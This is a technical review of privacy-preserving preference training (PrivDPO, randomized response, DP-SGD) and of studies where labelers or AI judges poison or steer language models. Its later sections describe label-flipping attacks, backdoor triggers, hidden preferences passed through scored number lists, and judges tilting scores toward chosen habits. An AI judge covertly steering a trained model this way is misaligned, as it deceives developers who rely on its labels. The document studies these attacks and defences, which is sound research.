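Randomized response followed by robust DPO's debiased loss gives exactly the same random gradient as PrivDPO, although Jiang and colleagues write that removing the bias from randomized response requires PrivDPO's special structure. With a flip rate of f, the debiased loss raises the weight of a kept label by f/(1 − 2f) and lowers the weight of a flipped one by 1 + f/(1 − 2f). For randomized response, f is 1/(1 + e^ε), so f/(1 − 2f) equals 1/(e^ε − 1), which is PrivDPO's adjustment.

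The two methods give different privacy guarantees if the developer trains on the data more than once. PrivDPO draws new noise on each pass, so two passes at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 2, while labels that the developer scrambles once stay at ε = 1.

### How close PrivDPO comes to training without privacy

Jiang and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, using each pair once. The table gives the models' reward accuracy and reward margin on held-out pairs at ε = 1. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs on which the trained policy favors the chosen response more strongly than the reference policy does. The reward margin is the average of βq.

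| Model | Measure | Randomized response | PrivDPO | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| | Margin | 0.109 | 0.316 | 0.393 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Accuracy | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| | Margin | 0.143 | 0.359 | 0.487 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Accuracy | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| | Margin | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.309 |

For Qwen at ε = 1, PrivDPO kept 92% of the accuracy above chance, and randomized response kept 70%. At ε = 0.5, they kept 64% and 58%. PrivDPO may have lost so little at ε = 1 because the dataset is large. If label privacy reduces information as predicted, HH-RLHF's 161,000 comparisons carry about as much information at ε = 1 as 34,000 comparisons with unaltered labels, which may be enough to train a model of this size reasonably well. At ε = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 9,700.

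PrivDPO's advantage in accuracy is less certain than its advantage in margin. On summaries of Reddit posts and on UltraFeedback, its margins at ε = 1 were more than twice those of randomized response for all three models, but its accuracy was only 0.4 to 2.1 points higher. Most results come from a single run, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about one point.

Two other baselines help separate the effects of bias and noise. Like PrivDPO, they are unbiased, but they allow any weight from −1 to 1, which requires more noise. One of them, Duchi's mechanism, adds noise with 4.8 times the variance of PrivDPO's when the true weight is 0.5 and ε = 1. At ε = 1, Duchi's mechanism gave larger margins than randomized response in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but lower accuracy in seven of them. Debiasing thus seems to strengthen the learned preferences, while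 getting their direction right depends more on low noise.

Better tuning might also narrow the gap between randomized response and PrivDPO. Jiang and colleagues used one learning rate for all their experiments and did not tune it for any particular method. At the first training step, PrivDPO's gradient at ε = 1 is the randomized-response gradient multiplied by 2.16, and the optimizer in these tests mostly cancels differences of scale, so PrivDPO's advantage must build up later. Without debiasing, scrambled labels stop increasing a pair's margin, on average, once it reaches 1.

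PrivDPO recovers quality because it restores the full average effect of every label, including labels from an untrusted labeler. Its results therefore show how much quality is lost by hiding individual labels, but not how much would be lost by limiting a labeler's influence.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well PrivDPO hides individual labels by attacking the trained models. The attacker sees a prompt and two responses and guesses that the labeler chose the response whose probability rose more during training. Some guesses are right because the model has learned general preferences, so they measured how much better the attack did on training pairs than on new pairs, then subtracted the same difference for the untrained model. The remaining advantage was 7 to 10 percentage points for plain DPO and at most about 1 point for PrivDPO at ε = 1, which means the PrivDPO model had learned the general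 pattern in the labels but retained little about individual ones.

### Written responses and larger models

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the models' written responses, this time at ε = 0.5. PrivDPO won 55% to 79% of comparisons against randomized response, depending on the model and dataset. Against DPO without privacy, it won about 49% on UltraFeedback with all three models, 43% to 49% on the summaries, and 40.2% (with Pythia) to 49% on HH-RLHF. The loss was therefore noticeable but not severe, even at an ε where the theory requires 17 times as many labels.

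Larger models were generally more accurate when trained with the noise. At ε = 0.5 on HH-RLHF, PrivDPO's accuracy was 59.4% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 63.2% with 7 billion, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion. Randomized response never exceeded 59.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that private training works at this scale without a notable loss of quality. However, they don't report accuracy for the three larger models trained without privacy, so their loss of accuracy is unknown.

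### Adding noise to the whole gradient

DP-SGD, the usual way to train a network privately, does much worse. It adds noise to every parameter. Jiang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-3B at ε = 16. Accuracy on HH-RLHF was 55%, and the reward margin was 0.01. The DPO loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.688, compared with 0.62 without privacy. Changing the clipping length from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference.

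The number of parameters explains most of this. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.37 per parameter, so across 3 billion parameters the noise vector was about 20,000 long. If the noise was added to the sum of a batch's gradients, as is usual, that sum was at most 64 long, because each gradient was clipped to a length of 1. Training also took six times as long as plain DPO and needed more than 80 GB of memory on each processor.

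DP-SGD protects more than PrivDPO because its guarantee covers the prompt and both responses as well as the label, but the extra protection does not help against a labeler who controls only labels. The guarantee is also weak at ε = 16, where changing one pair could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 8.9 million.

### Making only the reward model private

Noise does less damage when training updates fewer parameters. In a reward model where training updates only a last layer of 2,000 weights, the same noise would have a length of about 17 instead of 20,000. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* builds on this by making only the reward model private. For each prompt, the reference policy generates several responses, and the private reward model selects one. If noise makes the reward model useless, its choice is close to random,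 and the answer is about as good as the reference policy's. Noise in the policy itself can make the answers much worse.

The paper compares three methods in a simulation with seven features, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1. With a strong KL penalty (β = 2), the private reward model closed 57% of the gap between the reference policy and the best one. DPO with DP-SGD ended 4.8 times as far from the best policy as the reference policy was. The third method, which split the data between a private reward model and private reinforcement learning, did slightly worse than the reference policy.

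With β = 1, the private reward model and private DPO did equally well. With β = 0.5 and 100 comparisons, private DPO had a smaller gap, 0.18 against 0.32 for the private reward model, because a weak penalty lets errors in the reward model affect the policy more. By 1,000 comparisons, the private reward model was ahead again. The paper also reports that its method beat other private methods at every tested ε with Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model, trained on 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

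In its theory, privacy adds an error of d/(βN²ε²) to the ordinary error of d/(βN). With enough data, the added error is therefore negligible, as in the other central results. The theory assumes a linear reward, data that vary in every feature direction and a reference policy that covers the policies under consideration.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* instead tests a reward model trained on locally scrambled labels. It uses Llama-3.2-1B and 38,821 pairs from HH-RLHF, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The last column shows how many unscrambled labels would carry about as much information, based on the predicted loss of information from scrambling.

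| Training | Win rate | Equivalent unscrambled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.8% | – |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | 53.0% | 97 |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 55.4% | 2,300 |
| Private, ε = 2 | 60.7% | 22,500 |
| DPO without privacy | 70.4% | 38,821 |

The model learned nothing measurable from the equivalent of 97 labels, as the theory would lead one to expect. The flips may account for only part of the drop from 70.4% to 60.7%, because DPO is a different training method and the paper doesn't report results for its own method without privacy.

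### Labels that enter before preference training

Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before they run DPO. The labels determine which responses the model imitates in this step, so randomizing them only for DPO leaves the fine-tuning unprotected. An untrusted labeler could then use the fine-tuning to directly promote responses of its choice.

Jiang and colleagues close this gap by fine-tuning on both responses with equal weight. The model still learns the style and format of the data, but swapping the winner and the loser does not change the training loss. The labeler therefore has no influence at this stage, which random flips could not achieve. It is unclear how much this change affects quality. The non-private DPO models in their comparisons started from ordinary fine-tuning on preferred responses, so some of the measured drop in quality may come from the different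 starting point rather than from PrivDPO's noise.

The Llama-3.2-1B experiment appears to have this gap. It first fine-tuned the model on 38,821 preferred responses and later randomized the labels on the same number of preference pairs. If the responses came from those pairs, the true labels had already influenced the model before randomization.

PROPS, which Teku, Tian and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains in several stages and combines label DP with a form of PATE. According to Jiang and colleagues, this multi-stage training makes it hard to use with large models. They also say that PROPS fine-tunes on part of the data without privacy, so it doesn't give the same guarantee as PrivDPO even at the same ε. The privacy parameter ε doesn't limit a labeler whose answers fall in that unprotected part.

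### Private training on survey answers

Survey questions often have more than two possible answers, which makes random flips more damaging. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained models to predict how people answered 94 questions from the World Values Survey, on topics such as religion and gender equality. They took the median answer to each question as its label and had a language model reword each question 20 times. With four possible answers, randomized response at ε = 1 keeps the true label 48% of the time.

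With Qwen3.5-9B, the average error without privacy was 9.2% of the answer scale. The best result for randomized response was 8.9%, but it came at ε = 16, where the chance of changing a four-option label is about one in three million. With 1,500 training examples, almost certainly no label changed, so this was effectively training without privacy. DP-SGD did no better than 14.5%, even at ε = 513.

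Qi and colleagues also tried the exponential mechanism, which picks a label at random and strongly favors the answers that more people gave. Its best error was 12.9%, probably mainly because the mechanism settles on the most common answer instead of the median as ε grows, rather than because of the noise. Models trained on the most common answer did worse than models trained on the median even without privacy.

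A second experiment better shows how much alignment quality is lost at small ε. Qi and colleagues trained a model to reproduce how people in different countries answered multiple-choice opinion questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. With randomized response, it scored 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5, which is 39% and 96% of the improvement achieved without privacy.

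Noise also lowered the probability that models gave their top answer, an effect the score doesn't show. With little privacy, this probability averaged 75%, compared with 58% in the target. With strong privacy, it averaged below 51%. A model trained on noisy labels may thus give more weight to minority views, though it also understates how many people hold the majority view.

### Equal values of ε with unequal protection

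The studies use ε for guarantees that protect different things.

| Method | What one ε covers | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO (Jiang and colleagues) | One preference label | 0.5 to 2 |
| DP-SGD (Jiang and colleagues) | Prompt, both responses and label | 16 |
| Private reward model with scrambled labels | One preference label | 0.1 to 2 |
| Private reward model without scrambling, simulation | Prompt, both responses and label | 0.5 to 2 |
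| Randomized response on survey data (Qi and colleagues) | The median answer, in one training example | 1 to 20 on the opinion questions |
| Exponential mechanism on survey data (Qi and colleagues) | One person's answer, in one training example | Up to at least 32 |

The gap between per-label and per-labeler privacy is largest for someone who supplies many labels. Under PrivDPO at ε = 1 per label, a labeler with 50 labels has a combined ε of 50. AUP-RLHF at ε = 8 per labeler is much stricter for that person, even though its stated ε is eight times larger.

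Repeated examples cause the same problem in the survey data. All 20 rewordings of a question have the same median answer, and randomized response draws a new label for each rewording. At ε = 1 and with four options, about 9 or 10 of the 20 copies keep the true answer, while each wrong answer appears 3 or 4 times. Anyone who saw the scrambled dataset could usually tell the true answer. The guarantee for the question as a whole is ε = 20.

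Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the same ε does not necessarily give the same protection in each of their three methods, and that protecting a respondent who answered many questions would require a much larger ε. They leave that case to later work, and Jiang and colleagues likewise defer guarantees for a whole user.

### Safety behavior and other rare topics

None of these experiments measured safety behavior separately from average preference. Jiang and colleagues come closest, because GPT-4.1 judged the HH-RLHF responses on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But it gave a single verdict covering both, so a model that became more helpful and less careful could get the same score. The Llama-3.2-1B experiment reports a single win rate on helpfulness data, and Qi and colleagues measured agreement with survey answers.

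A small average loss may hide a larger one on rare topics, because random flips do the most damage where there are few labels. Suppose 200 comparisons cover one kind of dangerous request, and each honest label has a 60% chance of favoring the safer response. Without noise, the majority of the 200 labels would favor the safer response more than 99% of the time. With random flips, that figure falls to 89% at ε = 1 and 73% at ε = 0.5. With 20,000 such comparisons, the majority would almost always favor the safer response at either value of ε. A developer who checks only the average win rate could therefore miss the loss of a safety behavior that depends on a few hundred labels.

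## Experiments in which a labeler steers the trained model

How much quality to give up for protection depends on what a hostile labeler could do without it. Some experiments test this by letting an attacker flip chosen labels or add preference pairs. Others use labels that look harmless because the responses have nothing to do with the preference the labeler wants to pass on.

### How many labels an attack needs

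*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) examines how many preference pairs an attacker must add to a dataset before training produces a policy the attacker chose. This attacker is stronger than an untrusted labeler because it knows the whole training setup and writes responses as well as labels. For DPO, the number of pairs depends on the size of the existing dataset and on the parameters of the target and reference policies. As the target gets farther from the reference policy, a model trained with DPO increasingly tends to stay closer to the reference under attack than one trained with RLHF.

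In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues derive a limit for someone who can only flip labels. Let G be the length of the DPO gradient at the target policy's parameters, summed over a dataset with honest labels. Training settles at the target only if the flips cancel that gradient. For a log-linear policy with features of length at most 1, one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so

K ≥ G/(2β).

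Since G is a sum over the dataset, it generally grows in proportion to N. If the average gradient at the target has length 0.01 and β is 0.1, the attacker must flip at least 5% of the labels, regardless of the dataset's size. This limit applies to one exact target, though. A labeler who would accept any policy that favors a certain company can aim for the one that takes the fewest flips.

Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on small samples from Stanford Human Preferences. They flipped randomly chosen labels, used the resulting policy as the target, and checked whether their search could recover the flips. With 7 of 50 labels flipped, it found all seven. The attacked policy's response probabilities differed from the clean policy's by a total of 0.224, but from the target's by only 0.012. A larger test used 10 flips among 401 labels. Every target was reachable by design, so the experiment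 shows that an attacker can find the right flips, but not how many they would need to reach a policy of their own choosing.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) attacked full language models. Their attacker is an annotator who can set any label but can't change the responses. They used an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make the trained model write longer answers, then looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. The table shows how much longer the attacked models' answers were than those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

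| Dataset | Model | Extra length with 5% flipped | Reduction in flips | Extra length with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13% | 40% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 11% | 29% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 25% | 8% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30% | 27% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 108% | 30% | 87% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 163% | 20% | 127% |

The attack more than doubled the length of Llama-2's answers on HH-RLHF, although the results for those two models varied widely between runs. The attacker can flip fewer labels because many labels are redundant. If a reward model has n fixed features, its training depends on the labels only through n weighted sums, and many different sets of flips give the same sums, so the attacker can use the smallest set. This did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which had fewer training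 examples than the models had features. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features never reduces the number of flips needed to attack a fixed-feature reward model.

These attackers could choose which labels to flip from the whole dataset, but a single human labeler sees only part of it. Flipping 5% of HH-RLHF means flipping 8,040 labels. A labeler who received a random 4% of the pairs, roughly the share that each of the busiest HH-RLHF workers labeled, would see only about 320 of those 8,040. The results therefore apply more directly to an AI judge that labels everything than to one contractor.

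### Why much smaller shares sometimes suffice

Other studies report success with far fewer labels. *SAFER* (2025), which reviews this work, reports that it was enough to poison 0.5% of the pairs to put a backdoor into a model trained with DPO, and to flip 0.3% of the labels to manipulate a reward model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that experiments with PoisonBench, a benchmark for such attacks, showed a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the change in behavior.

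A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual word. Because the attacker plants the trigger, no honest pair contains it, and the model may learn about it only from that 0.5% of the dataset. An untrusted labeler can't edit prompts but could use a company's name as a natural trigger. However, honest labelers would also have judged pairs that mention the company, and their labels would counteract the untrusted labeler's.

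A model that learns the attacker's labels also doesn't necessarily behave as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train Pythia and Qwen on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which the model gave the attacker's preferred response the higher probability from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. Attacks on new prompts succeeded more often than before training, but the success rate stayed limited.

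One explanation in the paper is that DPO trains only the relative likelihood of two responses. A response can go from a thousand times less likely than the other to a thousand times more likely and still be so improbable that the model never writes it. A developer who checks only reward accuracy could therefore overestimate the damage. The developer could also underestimate it if the labeler favors responses the model already writes fairly often, because a much smaller change in relative likelihood is then enough.

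### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Magistrali and colleagues removed the topic from the responses. Their student, Qwen 2.5 7B, continued short sequences of numbers, producing five versions for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas. For each list, they calculated how much this instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to it. They chose the list with the largest increase as the winner and the one with the smallest as the loser.

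They then trained one copy of the student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with winners and losers swapped. They asked each copy 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favorite animal. If the labels carry the preference, the first copy should favor the target animal more than the second.

| Target animal | Gap in preference after DPO, in points | Gap after a second round | Questions on which the normal copy favored the animal more | Same, when the judge wrote its verdict |
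|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 13.3 | 8.2 | 82% | 0% |
| Lion | 13.2 | 9.6 | 96% | 12% |
| Panda | 1.4 | 0.2 | 52% | 34% |

The preference for cats and lions clearly transferred to the student, while the result for pandas was about chance level. A second round, in which the trained student wrote new lists for the judge, weakened the effect under DPO. It increased the much smaller effect of fine-tuning on the winning lists alone from 1.2 to 1.9 points for cats and from 2.3 to 3.7 for lions.

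The last column is closest to ordinary preference labeling. The judge saw two lists and wrote which one better reflected its inner preferences. These labels failed to pass on the preference, and the copy trained on swapped labels favored the target animal more often than the normal copy did. Transfer improved for two of the animals when the judge was a model that favored the animal because of earlier training. With the instruction added, the normal copy favored the target animal more often than the swapped copy on 84% of questions for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats.

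The main experiment gave the judge more influence than a labeler usually has. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per sample, but choosing a winner and a loser from five lists allows 20 outcomes, or up to 4.3 bits. They also used the judge's internal probabilities and subtracted those of a neutral judge, which removes most of what is unrelated to the animal. A developer who collects only written verdicts does neither of these things. The margins of error they report reflect variation across the 50 questions, not across repeated training runs, so some of the differences between animals could be due to chance.

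### Preferences that travel through scores

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses with positive results more likely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that there are no preference labels to corrupt if fixed rules produce the scores, for example by checking an answer to a math problem. If an AI judge produces the scores, they can be corrupted.

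Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge can pass a hidden preference to a student model through its scores. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was the student's own base model, either instructed to love one animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. Each list's score was the log probability the judge gave it. Kim and Choi did not subtract a neutral judge's score, so the preference accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect.

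Kim and Choi trained students in pairs that started from the same weights and saw the same prompts. In each pair, one student had a judge that preferred, for example, sloths, and the other had a judge that preferred lemurs. After 80 training steps, they measured how far apart the two students' preferences had moved. They tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and animal pair, with 8 to 28 pairs of students in each.

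Two combinations failed a check before judging because the students produced too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46 combinations, the preference moved in the judge's direction at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in twenty of these findings should be false. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

The shifts were small. In the combinations with established transfer, the odds of choosing one animal over the other differed between the two students by about 2% to 18%. A 7% difference in odds would move a 50% chance to 51.7%. Kim and Choi also sampled written answers in twelve combinations, and none showed a reliable change after correction for the number of tests. Individual runs varied so much that comparing a single pair of students was almost uninformative, which is another reason to be cautious about results from single training runs.

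Their best evidence that the preference itself caused the shift comes from two combinations in which they gave both students the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the part on which the judges differed. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared. Replacing each group's eight scores with their ranks had no detectable effect on the transfer, so the order of the responses was enough to transfer the preference.

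It would be hard to steer a model precisely this way. Judges told to hate an animal kept much of the same bias toward certain numbers, because the bias came largely from the animal's name appearing in the instructions. Across six combinations, telling the judge to love the animal produced transfer in five, telling it to hate the animal did so in three, and mentioning the animal neutrally did so in two.

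Kim and Choi also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, again with students that wrote only harmless lists. They trained 40 pairs of students for each of twelve combinations. By the end of training, four combinations had moved toward the judge's preference and two had moved away. For rudeness and harshness, one student's implied choices about how it answers shifted toward the judge by up to one percentage point at some stage of training.

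### Small tilts toward visible habits

A judge can have much more effect when the responses differ in a way it can recognize. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a watermark for AI judges, meant to reveal whether another developer trained a model on a judge's scores. The judge raises a good response's score by 5% of the scoring range if the response shows a chosen habit, and lowers it by the same amount if it shows the alternative. The habit might be a style of quotation marks or one of two standard ways to solve a programming problem.

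Training Llama-3-8B on scores tilted toward a single habit made that habit 18 to 33 percentage points more common in correct code answers and 44 to 65 points more common in correct math answers, compared with training on untilted scores. For a smaller Qwen model, the increases were 6 to 12 points. Task performance changed by −0.3 to +2.1 points, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the tilt.

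A limit on the score therefore doesn't translate into a similar limit on the policy. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why. If the judge raises one response's reward by t and lowers another's by t, the odds between them change by a factor of

e^(2t/β).

On a scale from 0 to 1 with t = 0.05, that factor is 2.7 when β = 0.1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.01. Li and colleagues treat the formula as a qualitative guide, because GRPO rescales the scores. They also show that the tilt cannot reverse the order of two responses whose honest scores differ by more than 10% of the range. A developer who audits the judge only on such pairs will therefore find every ranking correct.

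### Filters, random noise and smoothing

A content filter would probably have missed the animal preferences, because the student wrote every list and no list mentioned an animal. Removing suspicious responses works against attackers who supply text, but here the information is in which lists the labeler chose, and each choice looks reasonable on its own.

Randomized response flips binary labels, so it doesn't directly apply to scores. Even if the developer keeps only the ranking of eight responses, there are 40,320 possible orders, which can carry 15.3 bits, compared with one bit for a binary label. The developer could instead add Laplace noise, a standard method for numbers, to each score. On a scale from 0 to 100, protecting one score at ε = 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of 141, which would hide a 5-point tilt in that score.

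But averaging over many responses reduces the noise without removing the judge's consistent tilt. Suppose 20,000 responses are evenly divided between two habits, and the judge adds 5 points for one and subtracts 5 for the other. The noisy averages differ by 10 points, with a standard error of about 2, so the preference is still visible in the data, as with randomized binary labels.

Label smoothing doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which has no target label to soften. A developer might try something similar by pulling every score toward the group average by the same fraction, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would exactly undo this. That division can also make a slight preference count as much as a strong one. If four responses score 7.01 and four score 7.00, GRPO converts the scores to +1 and −1, as it would if they were 10 and 0. When the honest scores differ widely, adding 0.01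 makes almost no difference to any one response, but if the addition always favors the same feature, its effects add up over training.

### What a change of judge did

Kim and Choi's most useful result for judge rotation came from repeating the experiment with a different model as the judge, so that Llama judged the Qwen student and Qwen judged the Llama student. None of the 46 combinations met their standard for transfer. None of 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges met it either, though some of those judges came from the student's own family. The new judges still had the preference, and it still affected their scores, but they favored different lists than the student's own base model did. Those lists mostly didn't move the student's preference in a consistent direction.

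This suggests that a developer should avoid judges built on the model being trained, and that rotating among unrelated models could dilute a preference of this kind. It doesn't prove a limit on a judge's influence. The comparisons with the other family used only eight pairs of students per combination, while every established result with the student's own model used at least 16, so they could have missed weak transfer. Kim and Choi also never rotated judges within a run.

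The watermark experiments show more directly that using a judge from a different model family does not prevent steering. Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to score answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, tilting the scores toward four habits at once. The habits became 9 to 19 points more common across six sets of code and math problems not used in training. The tilt carried over because both models could recognize the habits in the text, whereas the animal preferences depended on accidental similarities between a judge and a student. An untrusted judge that favors a company would usually have something recognizable to reward.

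Rotating among ten judges should cut the average influence of one that skews its labels to about a tenth, but the habit the model learns from that judge may shrink by less if the other nine neither reward nor penalize it.

### The missing test against a hostile labeler

No published experiment appears to test randomized response, label DP or label smoothing on a language model against a labeler who chooses which preference labels to falsify. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), a study of attacks on DPO, cites earlier work that used differential privacy to defend against flipped labels. But recent research on private preference training deals with other kinds of attackers. Jiang and colleagues write that preference privacy is not a defense designed for particular attacks, and the attacks they list are attempts to extract training data. Qi and colleagues consider an attacker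 who inspects a finished model and doesn't supply any labels.

None of the closest experiments tests randomized labels against deliberate attacks in a language model. Yang and colleagues tested the debiased loss against targeted label flips and found that it did worse than plain DPO, but they did not randomize the labels, and their policy only chose among existing responses. Zhou, Wu and Orabona combined randomized response with false labels in a language model, but chose the false labels at random. Razmi and colleagues tested label DP against deliberate attacks, but on image classifiers.

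A direct test would give one labeler a random share of a preference dataset, perhaps 1%, 5% or 20%, and train models in pairs. Both models in a pair would start from the same weights and use the same data order and random label flips. The labeler would answer honestly for one model and pursue a hidden aim for the other, knowing the defense and its settings. The aim could be to favor one company's products in some tests and to pass an unrelated preference to the model in others. Researchers would repeat the comparison with plain DPO, randomized response with and without debiasing, labeler-level label DP, smoothing and rotation.

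Experiments would also need to measure how much the model learned from the honest labels under each defense. Without debiasing, random flips weaken honest and false labels alike, so a developer who trains longer to recover the lost quality may bring back the attack. Comparing the defenses at equal model quality would show whether this happens.

The number of training runs needed depends on which kind of influence the experiment measures. Detecting an average shift half as large as the variation between pairs takes about 32 pairs, by the formula Kim and Choi use. Detecting a rise in the probability of an outcome from 50% to 60%, the largest rise possible when one of ten judges is drawn for a whole run, takes almost 400 runs with the attack and as many without it. That many runs is realistic for a model with a billion parameters but very expensive for a large one. Even with enough runs, the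 failure of one attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed, so a cap on the labeler's influence would still need a proof.
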